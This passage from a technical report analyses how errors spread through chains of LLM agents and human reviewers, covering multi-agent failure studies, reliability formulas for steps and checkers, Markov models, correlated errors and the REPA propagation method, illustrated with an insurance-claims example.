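| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as the single agent, despite their factor of 4.4. The decentralised teams had the second-highest factor and the best success rate.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks and the single agent 34.9%, so the teams failed 0.57 times as often. On the Minecraft tasks, independent teams solved 17.0% and the single agent 56.8%, so the teams failed 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor Minecraft results mainly to coordination overhead. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object, while a centralised team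 divided these steps among three agents and used much of its fixed budget on messages. A team can therefore do worse than a single agent even if no error passes between its members.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their trace-level factor helped predict success, using a regression, a statistical model that estimates each variable's contribution while holding the others fixed. The factor's association with success was not significant (p = 0.658). If amplification had no effect, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about two times in three. The factor combined with the single agent's score did have a significant negative association with success (p = 0.022), which suggests that amplification hurts more where one agent already does well. But that result was no longer significant after a correction for testing 19 variables at once.

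This result is weak evidence that error propagation is harmless. Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement one trace-level factor and used it for all six benchmarks, so the regression could hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between arrangements, such as those between independent and centralised teams. The result is still a reason not to use 17.2 or 4.4 as a multiplier in a risk calculation.

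The breakdown by type of error is more useful, because some types became less common in the same teams where others became more common. Centralised teams left out needed context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. In hybrid teams, accumulated numerical errors rose to 26.4% from a baseline of 20.9% to 24.1%. A single amplification factor for a whole team would hide these differences. To learn what an agent does to a particular kind of error, and so build a response map, an experimenter has to put known errors into its input and measure its output.

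### Counting a reported error as a new one

Even a simple count of errors can be too high if it treats an agent's report of a mistake as another mistake. In June 2026 Carson Rodrigues published an experiment in which three agents planned a trip. The rate of false statements rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when every agent could read the others' outputs, and he concluded that one agent's error had contaminated its teammates. Rodrigues (2026) withdraws that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

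The team consisted of a planner, a booking agent and an advisor on matters such as the weather. Rodrigues deliberately gave the booking agent the wrong destination and told it to repeat its details in every update. An LLM judge then compared each agent's output with six facts about the trip, including the destination and the airport, and flagged any statement that conflicted with them. If the planner correctly pointed out that the booking record named Lisbon although the task specified Barcelona, the judge would still flag the sentence because it contained the wrong city.

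Rodrigues could not rescore the runs behind the June paper because he had kept only the judge's summaries of them. Instead, he used saved outputs from a later version of the experiment, in which the original judge had found a similar rise, from 0.289 to 0.554. Three LLMs, from three developers other than the agents' own, read 1,832 outputs. For each fact, they decided whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to someone else, gave the right value or didn't mention the fact.

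The main comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in 25 trials without communication and 10 in which they read one another's outputs.

| What counts as an error | Change when agents read one another's outputs |
|---|---|
| Anything the original judge flagged | +0.265 |
| Any wrong value, asserted or attributed (new judges) | +0.200 |
| Only wrong values that the output asserts (new judges) | −0.021 |

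The last change is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). So an apparent near-doubling of errors disappeared once the judges had to separate an agent's own claims from claims it was only reporting. In the trials with communication, none of the 50 outputs by the planner and the advisor asserted the wrong destination; 49 attributed it to another agent or source, and one gave the right destination.

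A short calculation shows how reporting alone could produce such an increase. In each trial the judge scored eight outputs, of which five came from the planner and the advisor. If all five mention the wrong city and its airport, two of the six facts, the average score rises by

5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208

even if neither agent believes the wrong value. Reports by these two agents actually added 0.204. A system in which agents openly dispute each other's mistakes would therefore get a worse score than one in which they keep quiet.

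The correction has limits too. All the new labels come from LLMs, and Rodrigues had not yet obtained the human labels he planned for 120 outputs. The prompts also asked agents to point out conflicts, which encourages reporting, although agents still reported some in later trials without that request. Some errors may still have spread, since 2 of 40 teammate outputs from agents running on the model Llama asserted the wrong destination. In a new set of 40 trials per condition, communication lowered asserted errors by 0.051 when two judges had to agree that an output asserted a wrong value, but raised them by 0.016 when one judge was enough. If the LLM labels are right, Rodrigues's results rule out a large contamination effect in the runs he rescored, but they don't rule out agents sometimes adopting a teammate's error.

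### Do these findings apply to newer models?

The traces are older than the studies that analyse them. The CaptainAgent teams ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the MAST traces come from GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, so their percentages describe agents from about two years earlier. *MASIF*, from October 2026, also took 1,048 of its 1,828 traces from the MAST collection. Kim and colleagues used somewhat newer models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, and we can't infer their error rates from any of these studies.

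Some of the patterns recur in newer research, however, including two papers that Wang and colleagues cite. Zhao, Li and colleagues' *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents and also found that errors began early and became visible much later. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately introduced faults into agents' tools. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. This matters for chains because an error that one agent passes to the next normally looks like a plausible value, such as the "2" in the insurance clerk's record, which triggers no error message.

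*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to three newer models and included successful runs for comparison. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification was still common in failed runs, but its frequency varied a lot between models, and many runs succeeded despite it. The gap between failed and successful runs doesn't measure how much harm incorrect verification did, because failed runs are also more likely to contain an error for the checker to miss.

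The most encouraging result comes from Rodrigues, who repeated his trip-planning experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. When the agents could read one another's outputs, the rate of asserted errors fell from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge, and from 0.212 to 0.047 according to another. Communication apparently helped the agents remove the error. However, there were only 16 trials in each condition, and both judges were also Claude models. The task was also easy, because a wrong city is easy to notice when a teammate's own instructions name the right one. In many of Wang and colleagues' runs, the contrary evidence was hard to find in a long log. Opus 5.5 might use such evidence much better than GPT-4o did, but we can't tell from an experiment on trip planning.

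A system's design also limits how much of MAST applies to it. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Cemri and colleagues based MAST on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own private information. Other failures arise only when information is private, such as one agent never discovering that another could have done the job. An insurer whose coverage agent exchanges messages with a repair company's agent would have to watch for this second group.

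A bigger gap for chains of people and AI agents is that the 95 runs involved no people. No clerk entered the facts and no reviewer approved the answer, so we can't tell from the episode records how often a person would have caught the error. In 92 of the runs, the agents also took no action in any shared or outside system. An agent that gives a wrong answer in a test can start again, but the insurer's payment agent would already have sent the money.

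## Can chain reliability be calculated from the reliability of each step?

A designer can't work out how often a chain will succeed from a collection of failed runs. Engineers often estimate the reliability of a new system from measurements of its parts, and the same method can work for chains of people and AI agents. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires the right error rate for each step, and people often measure a different one.

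### Steps in series

Engineers call a system in which every part must work a series system. If a chain has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. For ten steps that are each right 97% of the time, this is

0.97¹⁰ = 0.737.

More than a quarter of the results are wrong, even though each agent looks dependable by itself. Each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for the whole chain to be right 95% of the time.

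Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives this formula for chains of LLM agents under attack. It rests on four assumptions:

- The steps err independently.
- Every step has the same error rate.
- No later agent repairs an earlier error.
- Any error makes the final result wrong.

If the steps have different error rates, an analyst can multiply their individual reliabilities, as in the insurance calculation. If later agents repair some errors, the chain's reliability is at least pⁿ. Dependence between steps is harder to handle because it can make the chain either more or less reliable than the calculated value.

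### Adding an imperfect checker

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) extends the series formula to a chain with a checker after every step and describes the checker with four numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Catch rate: the share of wrong steps that the checker flags | 0.60 |
| r | Fix rate: the share of flagged errors that the system then repairs | 0.90 |
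| f | False-alarm rate: the share of right steps that the checker flags | 0.05 |
| b | Breakage rate: the share of false alarms that lead to a harmful "correction" | 0.20 |

The reliability of a checked step is

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The first term counts the right steps that survive the check, and the other counts the errors that the checker catches and the system repairs. With p = 0.97 and the example values,

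p′ = 0.97 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.20) + 0.03 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.9765,

and ten steps succeed 78.8% of the time. That is a modest gain from ten checks that each catch most errors. Right steps outnumber wrong ones by 97 to 3, so even a low false-alarm rate does a lot of damage.

| Checker | Reliability of one step | Ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9700 | 73.7% |
| No false alarms | 0.9862 | 87.0% |
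| False alarms on 5% of right steps | 0.9765 | 78.8% |
| False alarms on 10% of right steps | 0.9668 | 71.3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chain would be more reliable without the checker. The checker helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb, which in this example means a false-alarm rate below about 8.4%. If the agents improve until each step is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 2.7%, so a checker that was useful with an older model can do harm with a better one.

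### One company's measurements

Dastidar works for Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, and tested the company's own product. In one test of 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook, ordinary spreadsheet software recalculated its formulas, and a small model that Leni had trained compared the new values with the instructions.

The check ran on 397 tasks. Forty of the workbooks contained an error, and the checker flagged eight of them (a 20% catch rate). The system repaired six of those eight (a 75% fix rate). The checker raised no false alarms on the other 357 workbooks. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, spanning about 10% to 35% for the catch rate and 41% to 93% for the fix rate.

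The six repairs raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. The whole product scored 11 points higher than the bare model, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as its instructions and tools.

Dastidar points out that the formula gives the same gain of 1.5 points. This isn't a test of the formula, because the error rate, catch rate and fix rate all come from the same tasks:

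40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 = 6/397.

The other numbers cancel, leaving the number of repairs divided by the number of tasks. A real test would measure the rates on one set of tasks and use them to predict the results on another. The study also treats each spreadsheet as a single step, so it can't show whether checks become more valuable in longer chains, as the formula predicts. Dastidar once found support for that prediction in another benchmark, but it disappeared after he corrected a score that mixed single attempts with the best of several attempts.

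The rates are still useful for deciding what to improve. The system repaired all but two of the errors that the checker flagged, so better repairs could rescue at most two more tasks. A checker that also caught the 32 missed errors would rescue about 24 more tasks with the same fix rate.

### Rejecting a result and trying again

An agent can discard a flagged result and start again instead of repairing it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how reliable this makes a chain when the checker is imperfect. In the theorem, each result undergoes t checks. If any check rejects the result, the agent makes a fresh attempt, and it repeats this until a result passes every check.

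In the symbols used above, one attempt is right and passes with probability A, or is wrong and passes with probability B, where

A = p(1 − f)ᵗ and B = (1 − p)(1 − c)ᵗ.

All other attempts end in rejection. The result that finally passes is therefore wrong with probability

q = B / (A + B),

and getting it takes 1/(A + B) attempts on average. If these rates are the same at every step, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

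With the same error, catch and false-alarm rates as before, a single check lets through a wrong result in 1.3% of steps, and ten steps succeed 87.9% of the time. With two checks, ten steps succeed 94.7% of the time and need about 1.14 attempts per step. Retrying succeeds more often than repairing, which had a 78.8% success rate, mainly because a false alarm now wastes an attempt instead of sometimes making a right answer wrong. Further checks reduce the error rate only if each is more likely to accept a right result than a wrong one, and every extra check also rejects more right results.

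The theorem requires repeated attempts at a step to be independent. This is a strong assumption, because a model may misread the same document in the same way every time. Suppose the agent's 3% error rate comes entirely from steps that it gets wrong on every attempt. The checker will reject some of these results, but the agent will keep producing wrong ones until one passes, so the error rate stays at 3%.

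Zhao and colleagues tested the simpler series formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model performed chains of 16 calculations, each starting from the previous answer, a number of up to 16 digits. They had estimated an error rate of 4.9% per step from separate data, which implied that 44.8% of chains would succeed. In the test, 51 of 100 succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. The task suits the formula unusually well because later steps almost never turn a wrong number back into the right one.

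But error rates varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, and a single average rate described the repeated attempts poorly. A designer who uses an average can thus forecast the whole chain reasonably well and still misjudge how much retrying would help.

### Markov models for chains with loops

The series formula assumes that work passes through each step once. When a reviewer returns a decision to the agent that made it, the number of steps is no longer fixed. A Markov chain can represent this loop as a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the others, where the next move depends only on the current state. In an absorbing Markov chain, the process eventually reaches an end state that it never leaves, which in a reliability model is either success or failure.

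In the insurance example, we count only the coverage agent's own errors and assume that the reviewer approves every right decision. She approves 40% of the wrong ones and returns the other 60%. Claims that the agent got wrong once are probably difficult, so we assume that it gets half of the returned claims wrong again.

| Current state | Moves to success | Moves to "wrong decision in review" | Moves to failure |
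|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts its first decision | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Wrong decision in review | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The reviewer receives a wrong decision an average of 0.03 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.043 times per claim. She approves it 40% of the time, so 0.043 × 0.40 = 1.7% of claims end in failure. The earlier figure of 1.2% is correct only if somebody always fixes the errors she catches.

Larger chains need the same calculation in matrix form. The probability of eventual success is

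s(I − Q)⁻¹u,

where Q contains the probabilities of moving between the states that aren't end states, u contains each such state's probability of moving straight to success, s marks the starting state, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of visits to each state. A similar formula gives the probability of success within a fixed number of steps, which is useful when an agent has a limited budget.

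Software engineers have used these models since at least 1980. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes how to fit them to traces of LLM agents. A program first converts each step in a trace into a list of features, such as the tool the agent used or the error code it received. It then groups similar steps into states and counts how often the agents moved from each state to the others and to success or failure. It adds one to every count so that a move missing from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero.

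The fitted model then has to pass two tests. One uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, to check whether also using the previous state would improve the predictions enough to justify the complexity. The other, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how long successful runs took with how long the model predicts they should take. Both tests are necessary. On 15 sets of simulated traces in which the next move depended on both the current and previous states, the Akaike test rejected all of the models and the timing test rejected none.

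The method also predicted results on new traces fairly well. For each of seven simulated agent systems, the program fitted a model to 200 traces and predicted the share of another 200 that would succeed within any given number of steps. The predictions were never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. However, an absorbing Markov chain had generated all of these traces, so the result shows that the method can recover such a chain, but not that real agents behave like one.

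The states may leave out information that affects whether a run succeeds, because they describe visible behaviour, such as planning or calling a tool. An agent with a false belief about the task may make the same tool call as an agent without one, and the model would put both in the same state even though their chances of success are very different. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, errors typically stayed hidden for several steps. An analyst could add a state for "carries an undetected error", but would need some other way to find out which runs were in it.

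### Do correlated errors make long chains worse?

Two publications from 2026 appear to disagree about dependence between steps. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that long tasks fail more often than the series formula predicts because errors are positively correlated. Maloyan shows that if each step's error rate stays fixed and the errors are positively associated, the chance that every step succeeds is at least as high as it would be if the errors were independent. Positive association means, roughly, that success in some steps never makes success in the others less likely. Positive correlation between each pair of steps doesn't guarantee this when there are three or more steps.

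The two claims are compatible because they hold different things fixed. If a chain has ten steps with a 3% error rate each, and all the errors fall on the same difficult 3% of cases, the chain succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 73.7% if the errors were independent. Errors are equally common either way, but when they fall on the same cases, most of them occur in chains that have already failed, so they cause no additional failures.

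Now suppose the first agent leaves out a useful detail in one case in five. The omission doesn't make the result wrong by itself, but it raises the error rate in each of the nine later steps from 3% to 10%. The chain then succeeds only 66.5% of the time.

| How the errors arise | Average error rate in steps 2–10 | Ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3% | 73.7% |
| All on the same 3% of cases | 3% | 97.0% |
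| More often after an omission | 4.4% | 66.5% |
| Independently, at the higher average rate | 4.4% | 64.7% |

The last two rows show that Maloyan's result holds even here. The errors cluster in the cases with an omission, which makes the chain slightly more reliable than one with independent errors and the same average error rates. Reliability still falls because the average error rates are higher.

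An analyst can avoid the problem by measuring each step's success rate only in cases where all the earlier steps were right. If any error makes the whole chain fail, the product of these rates is exactly the chain's reliability, whether or not the steps are independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves a related bound. If each step's error rate is at most ε, whatever happened earlier, then all n steps succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

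The insurer should therefore use the coverage agent's 3% error rate on correct summaries, not the 8.7% that includes inherited errors. Multiplying 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.913 would count the inherited errors twice and put the share of right decisions before review at 86% instead of 91%.

The evidence that correlated errors make real agents worse is weak. Khanal and colleagues ran ten models on 396 tasks in four groups, from those that take people under five minutes to those that take over two hours. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33.0% on long tasks, but the model solved only 22.2% of them. Khanal and colleagues say this is because an agent tends to persist in an early mistake.

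Persisting in a fatal error can't explain it, because that chain has already failed. Either some early errors must be survivable but make later ones more likely, like the omission in the example, or long tasks must have harder steps. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the long tasks were harder from the start.

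The factor of four is also only a rough estimate, and a factor of 5.4 would remove the gap for Qwen3 30B. Of the ten models for which Khanal and colleagues publish success rates, only two did worse on long tasks than the same calculation predicts, while eight did better. On medium tasks, which they treat as twice as long as short ones, six did worse than predicted.

### Dependence between checkers

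Positive dependence helps a chain of steps, which works only if all of them succeed, but hurts a group of redundant checkers, which needs only one to catch the error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves this for repeated trials that share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. If the average success rate stays the same, the shared condition raises the chance that every trial succeeds and lowers the chance that at least one does. For checkers with fixed catch rates, this kind of dependence always makes it more likely that all of them miss the error.

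The effect can be large even if the checkers never consult each other. The insurance reviewer described earlier catches 95% of arithmetic errors but only 25% of overlooked policy exclusions, so she catches 60% of an equal mix. The table compares several reviewers like her with reviewers who each have an independent 60% chance of catching any error.

| Number of reviewers | Errors that all miss, if misses are independent | Errors that all miss, if exclusions are harder for everyone |
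|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.1% |

A third reviewer adds little because nearly all the remaining errors are overlooked exclusions. A reviewer who specialises in exclusions would help much more, even with the same overall catch rate.

AI checkers show signs of the same problem. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra accepted errors it had made naturally at a different rate from errors the researchers had planted. A catch rate measured on planted errors may therefore be wrong for natural ones. Guo gives an example of a regulatory assistant that generates three candidates for each of 12 steps and takes a majority vote. If the candidates were independent, at most 3.2% of chains would fail, but Guo reports a measured rate of 4.7% and attributes the difference to candidates making the same mistakes.

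Dependence should be strongest when a model checks its own work. Dastidar tried this by replacing Leni's small checker with the model that had edited the spreadsheets, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. That is a difference of only four tasks between single runs. The small checker had also been trained specifically for the job, so its advantage may have come from that training instead of its independence. To separate the two, Dastidar would need to test a general-purpose model from another developer as the checker.

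## How can a model track changes in an error as it passes between agents?

The reliability formulas treat each step as right or wrong. That is enough to count failures, but one kind of error often turns into another, and the next agent's response depends on the kind. Suppose the insurance clerk leaves the number of damaged rooms blank. If the extraction agent also leaves it blank, the coverage agent will probably ask for the number. If the extraction agent writes "one room" because most leaks damage one room, the coverage agent has no reason to ask, and the insurer may pay the wrong amount. A right-or-wrong model puts both summaries in the same state, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes.

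### Rules for kinds of failure

Safety engineers worked on this problem long before there were LLM agents. In 1993 Fenelon and McDermid introduced the Failure Propagation and Transformation Notation, which Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues, in *Model-based Dependability Analysis*, describe in a review of such methods. An engineer draws each component as a box with inputs and outputs, and writes logical equations for the failures that can leave it. For the coverage agent, one equation might be:

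wrong sum = (wrong room count AND payment depends on rooms) OR misread policy

The engineer can work forwards from a fault to its effects, or backwards from a failure to its possible causes. According to Sharvia and colleagues, somebody has to do each analysis by hand, which is a nuisance when the design keeps changing.

Wallace's Failure Propagation and Transformation Calculus, from 2005, is easier to automate. Each component gets a set of rules stating which kind of failure comes out when a given kind goes in. A component can create a failure, pass it on, transform it into another kind or absorb it. "Normal" counts as a kind too, so a rule that starts with "normal" describes the creation of an error. These are possible rules for two agents in the insurance example:

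| What goes in | What the extraction agent produces | What the coverage agent produces |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, or missing if it overlooks an entry | Normal, or a wrong sum if it misreads the policy |
| Obvious typing error | Normal | Normal |
| Missing value | Invented value | A question to the clerk |
| Invented value | Invented value | Wrong sum, unless the guess was right |
| Wrong value | Wrong value | Wrong sum |

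A program starts by feeding "normal" into every agent and listing what comes out. Whenever a new kind of failure reaches an agent, the program applies the rule for that kind, and it stops when nothing new appears. Because the list of kinds is finite, the program will stop even if the workflow graph contains a loop. *FPTC* describes software that calculates a whole system's failure behaviour in this way from engineers' existing design models.

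In the insurance example, the rules show a problem that error rates would not. The coverage agent handles a missing value safely, but it never receives the blank in the clerk's record because the extraction agent has filled it in. The insurer could fix this without making either agent more accurate, by telling the extraction agent to leave blanks unfilled.

Engineers can also attach such rules to a design written in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing systems that rely on software. In its error annex, a component that creates an error is called a source, one that stops it from spreading is called a sink, and an error's route through a component is called a path. Engineers can also specify which errors a component must not pass on, and these specifications work as contracts. Suppose the coverage agent's designer assumes that every number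 in the summary comes from the record, but the extraction agent's designer has never promised that. Comparing the two contracts exposes the gap before anyone processes a claim.

The rules show which errors can occur but not how often. Sharvia and colleagues describe a later extension that adds probabilities, but point out that the original calculus needs a separate analysis for every failure or combination of failures. LLM agents make both problems worse. The same agent may invent a value on one claim and leave a blank on the next, so an accurate table might list almost every kind of output for every kind of input, which wouldn't help anyone choose a safeguard.

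### The chance that an error gets through

Measured probabilities can separate common paths from rare ones. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, define error permeability as

P(error in an output | error in an input).

They estimate the probability that an error passes from each input of a module to each output by deliberately introducing faults. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that an error travels its full length. If the extraction agent passes on 90% of wrong room counts, and 80% of wrong counts in the summary change the coverage agent's decision, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the clerk's wrong counts will affect the decision. If the clerk gets the count wrong in 1% of claims, the error will affect the decision in 0.72% of claims.

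Permeability can be measured without knowing how often errors occur, but it depends on the kind of error and the module's workload. Multiplication is safe only if the coverage agent responds to errors altered by the extraction agent as it did to the test errors. If the extraction agent rewords "2 rooms" as "damage to several rooms", the 80% may not apply.

Hiller and colleagues also warn that a permeability of zero doesn't prove a module is safe, because the error may have damaged its internal state without yet showing in the output. An AI agent with a memory, for example, could store a wrong fact from one claim and use it on another. When tracing paths, they follow a module's feedback loop only once. This finds the most likely path, since repeating the loop can't raise a product of numbers below 1, but it doesn't give the total chance that the error gets through by any route.

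Hiller, Jhumka and Suri add in *EPIC* (2004) that the path an error is most likely to take may not be the one where it does the most damage. An insurer that checks only the handoffs most likely to pass errors on could use up its reviewer's time on minor errors such as misspelt addresses.

### Measuring how each agent changes an error

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures both the size and the kind of an error as LLM agents pass it on. Its method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), uses measurements of the individual agents to predict how an error will affect the final answer.

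The researchers begin with paired runs, in which a team of agents answers the same question twice with the same models and workflow. In one run, they plant an error, such as a changed name or date. The answer from the clean run serves only as a reference, so it needn't be right. In the runs used for prediction, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the models choose words, to zero so that the two answers are less likely to differ by chance.

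An LLM called the observer then compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error, called channels: factual errors, hallucinations (invented content), unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task.

From these scores, Yu and colleagues estimate two maps for each agent. The input map A describes how the planted error and the errors in other agents' messages show up in what the agent receives. The response map M describes how the agent turns the error in its input into the error in its output:

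input error = A × (planted error and errors in incoming messages)

output error = M × input error.

Keeping the maps separate shows why an error shrank. A low value in A means that little of the error reached the agent, while a low value in M means that the agent received it but rejected or corrected it. Both maps are matrices with no negative entries. Yu and colleagues fit them by ridge regression, which finds the closest match to the measurements while penalising large coefficients.

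To predict a new run, they measure the planted error only where it enters. They then apply the maps in the order the agents work, using each agent's predicted output to calculate the next agent's input. If several agents send messages to the same one, the model adds their contributions.

Loops need one more step. An agent that speaks three times in a debate becomes three nodes, one for each turn, so the graph no longer contains a loop. The predicted error in the final answer is then

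C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz.

The planted error is z, and B carries it into the inputs of the agents that receive it. M now contains the response maps of all the agents, and W carries errors from each agent's output through the next agent's two maps. C selects the final answer, and I is again the identity matrix. Each power of W covers the routes with that many handoffs, and the powers go up to L, the number of handoffs in the longest route.

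### An example with two kinds of error

Suppose the insurer tracks only wrong facts and unsupported claims, and combines each agent's A and M into a single map. The clerk's record contains a wrong fact of size 0.5 and no unsupported claims, which we write as (0.5, 0). All the numbers are invented.

The extraction agent's map has the rows (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5). Its summary therefore contains

wrong facts: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.40

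unsupported claims: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The coverage agent's map has the rows (1.1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), so its decision contains

wrong facts: 1.1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.44

unsupported claims: 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25.

The decision contains unsupported claims that were not in the record. For example, the agents may have explained the wrong number of rooms by adding that water ran under a door. Someone who measured only wrong facts would see a fall from 0.50 to 0.44 and conclude that the chain attenuates errors. A measure of overall size, the square root of the sum of squares, would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51.

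The maps also show where to intervene. Of the 0.25 in unsupported claims, 0.16 comes from the coverage agent's response to wrong facts and 0.09 started with the extraction agent. If the insurer can stop only one agent from inventing explanations, it should choose the coverage agent.

### How well does REPA predict?

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. The models answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They worked in six arrangements: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh in which agents exchange messages more freely.

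Yu and colleagues found that putting a factual error into the input that the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points when they put the error into one agent's input, probably because the other agents still had the correct text. The insurance chain is closer to the shared case, because if the clerk's record is wrong, no later agent has a correct version to compare it with.

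They then compared REPA with three simpler methods, which predict the error in the final answer directly from the planted error and ignore the agents in between. The table shows the results averaged over the three models. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of conditions, from least to most affected, matches the measured order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

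| Method | Rank correlation | Average error of the predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for all channels | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| One multiplier for each channel | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Direct regression: one matrix, so kinds can change | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| REPA: maps for every agent | 0.84 | 0.23 |

Allowing one kind of error to turn into another raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.47, which supports tracking each kind separately. REPA was even better, by a wide margin, at ranking the conditions, but only slightly better at predicting their scores. Its average error of 0.23 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. REPA can help an insurer find which workflow is most sensitive to a wrong record, but its predicted scores are too rough to use as forecasts.

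The comparison also favours REPA. The direct regression pools runs in which the error entered at different points, so it makes the same prediction for a given planted error whether one agent receives it or all of them do. REPA's equations include the point of entry, and since the point of entry mattered so much for accuracy, some of REPA's lead may come from that information alone. A fairer comparison would use a separate direct regression for each point of entry, but this would require full runs for every one, which REPA is meant to avoid.

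Similar tests in ten subject areas gave rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.93, with an average of 0.81. REPA ranked conditions well for questions about both DNA (0.93) and photosynthesis (0.82), but its predicted scores had an average error of 0.02 for DNA and 0.39 for photosynthesis. So an insurer couldn't assume that a model accurate on water damage would also be accurate on theft.

### Can the observer's scores be trusted?

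All of these results depend on an LLM's scores. To check several candidate observers, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 grade 200 pairs of answers, each with two differently worded prompts, and used the average as a reference. They chose DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the main observer. Its agreement with the reference was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. The reference models' scores agreed less on faithfulness to the source, so Yu and colleagues concentrate on factual errors and hallucinations.

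However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this check can't validate the prediction results, which came from an older procedure. In that procedure, the observer scored differences directly and also received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. An observer that has seen this description may find the error too readily in every agent's output, which would make the error's path look more regular than it was. The 0.84 is therefore promising, but the test needs repeating with an observer that hasn't seen the description.

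Two outputs can also differ without there being a new error. An agent may report the planted error without believing it, as in Rodrigues's experiment. Yu and colleagues therefore score error severity separately, and warn that REPA's sensitivity measure isn't a probability of failure.

### Choosing which agent to repair

A model of error propagation can also help find the agent that caused a problem. Yu and colleagues measure how much each agent's work has deteriorated compared with a healthy run, then subtract the part that deterioration in earlier agents would explain. Suppose the extraction agent's work worsens by 0.6 and the coverage agent's by 0.5. If the coverage agent's work normally worsens by 0.8 for each unit of deterioration in the extraction agent's, then 0.48 of its 0.5 comes from the extraction agent, and the insurer should repair that agent.

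In a test of this method, REPA located the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a simpler method based on each agent's own change. But the fault was always in the first agent, which was instructed to output a placeholder instead of doing its job, and a plausible wrong value would be much harder to trace.

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent should receive additional evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to a model's input. Giving these passages to one agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

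Most of the 19-point gain comes from having evidence at all. The study doesn't test giving the same passages to an agent picked at random, which would isolate the effect of choosing the agent. These runs also had no planted errors, so the gain doesn't show that retrieval stopped errors from spreading. The more relevant comparison is with giving the passages to every agent. Giving them only to the agent REPA chose used 55% to 60% as many tokens, and accuracy was 4 points higher on the largest model, 2 points lower on the smallest and more than 2 points lower on the third.

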